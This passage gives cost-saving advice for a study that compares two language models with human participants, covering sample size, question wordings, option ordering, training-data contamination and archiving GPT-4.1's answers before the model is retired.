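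The safest way to save is to recruit fewer people. With 500 instead of 1,000, each problem would still have 50 answers, and the interval would widen only a little as long as differences between problems remain the main source of uncertainty. The next options are to run the reasoning condition fewer times and to use one wording instead of three, although the conclusions would then apply only to that wording. The researchers could also drop the 60 famous originals if they don't need to know whether either model has learned them.

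Even the cheapest study should present the options in both orders, use exact model names and alternate requests between the models, because these steps cost almost nothing. If its purpose is to find out what the training changed, it should also test the newer model without reasoning. A team with no money for participants can use published human data, but should say that the results may have been in the models' training data. GPT-4.1 is due to become unavailable in January 2027, so a team that can't yet afford the human sample should collect and archive the model's answers first and recruit people later.
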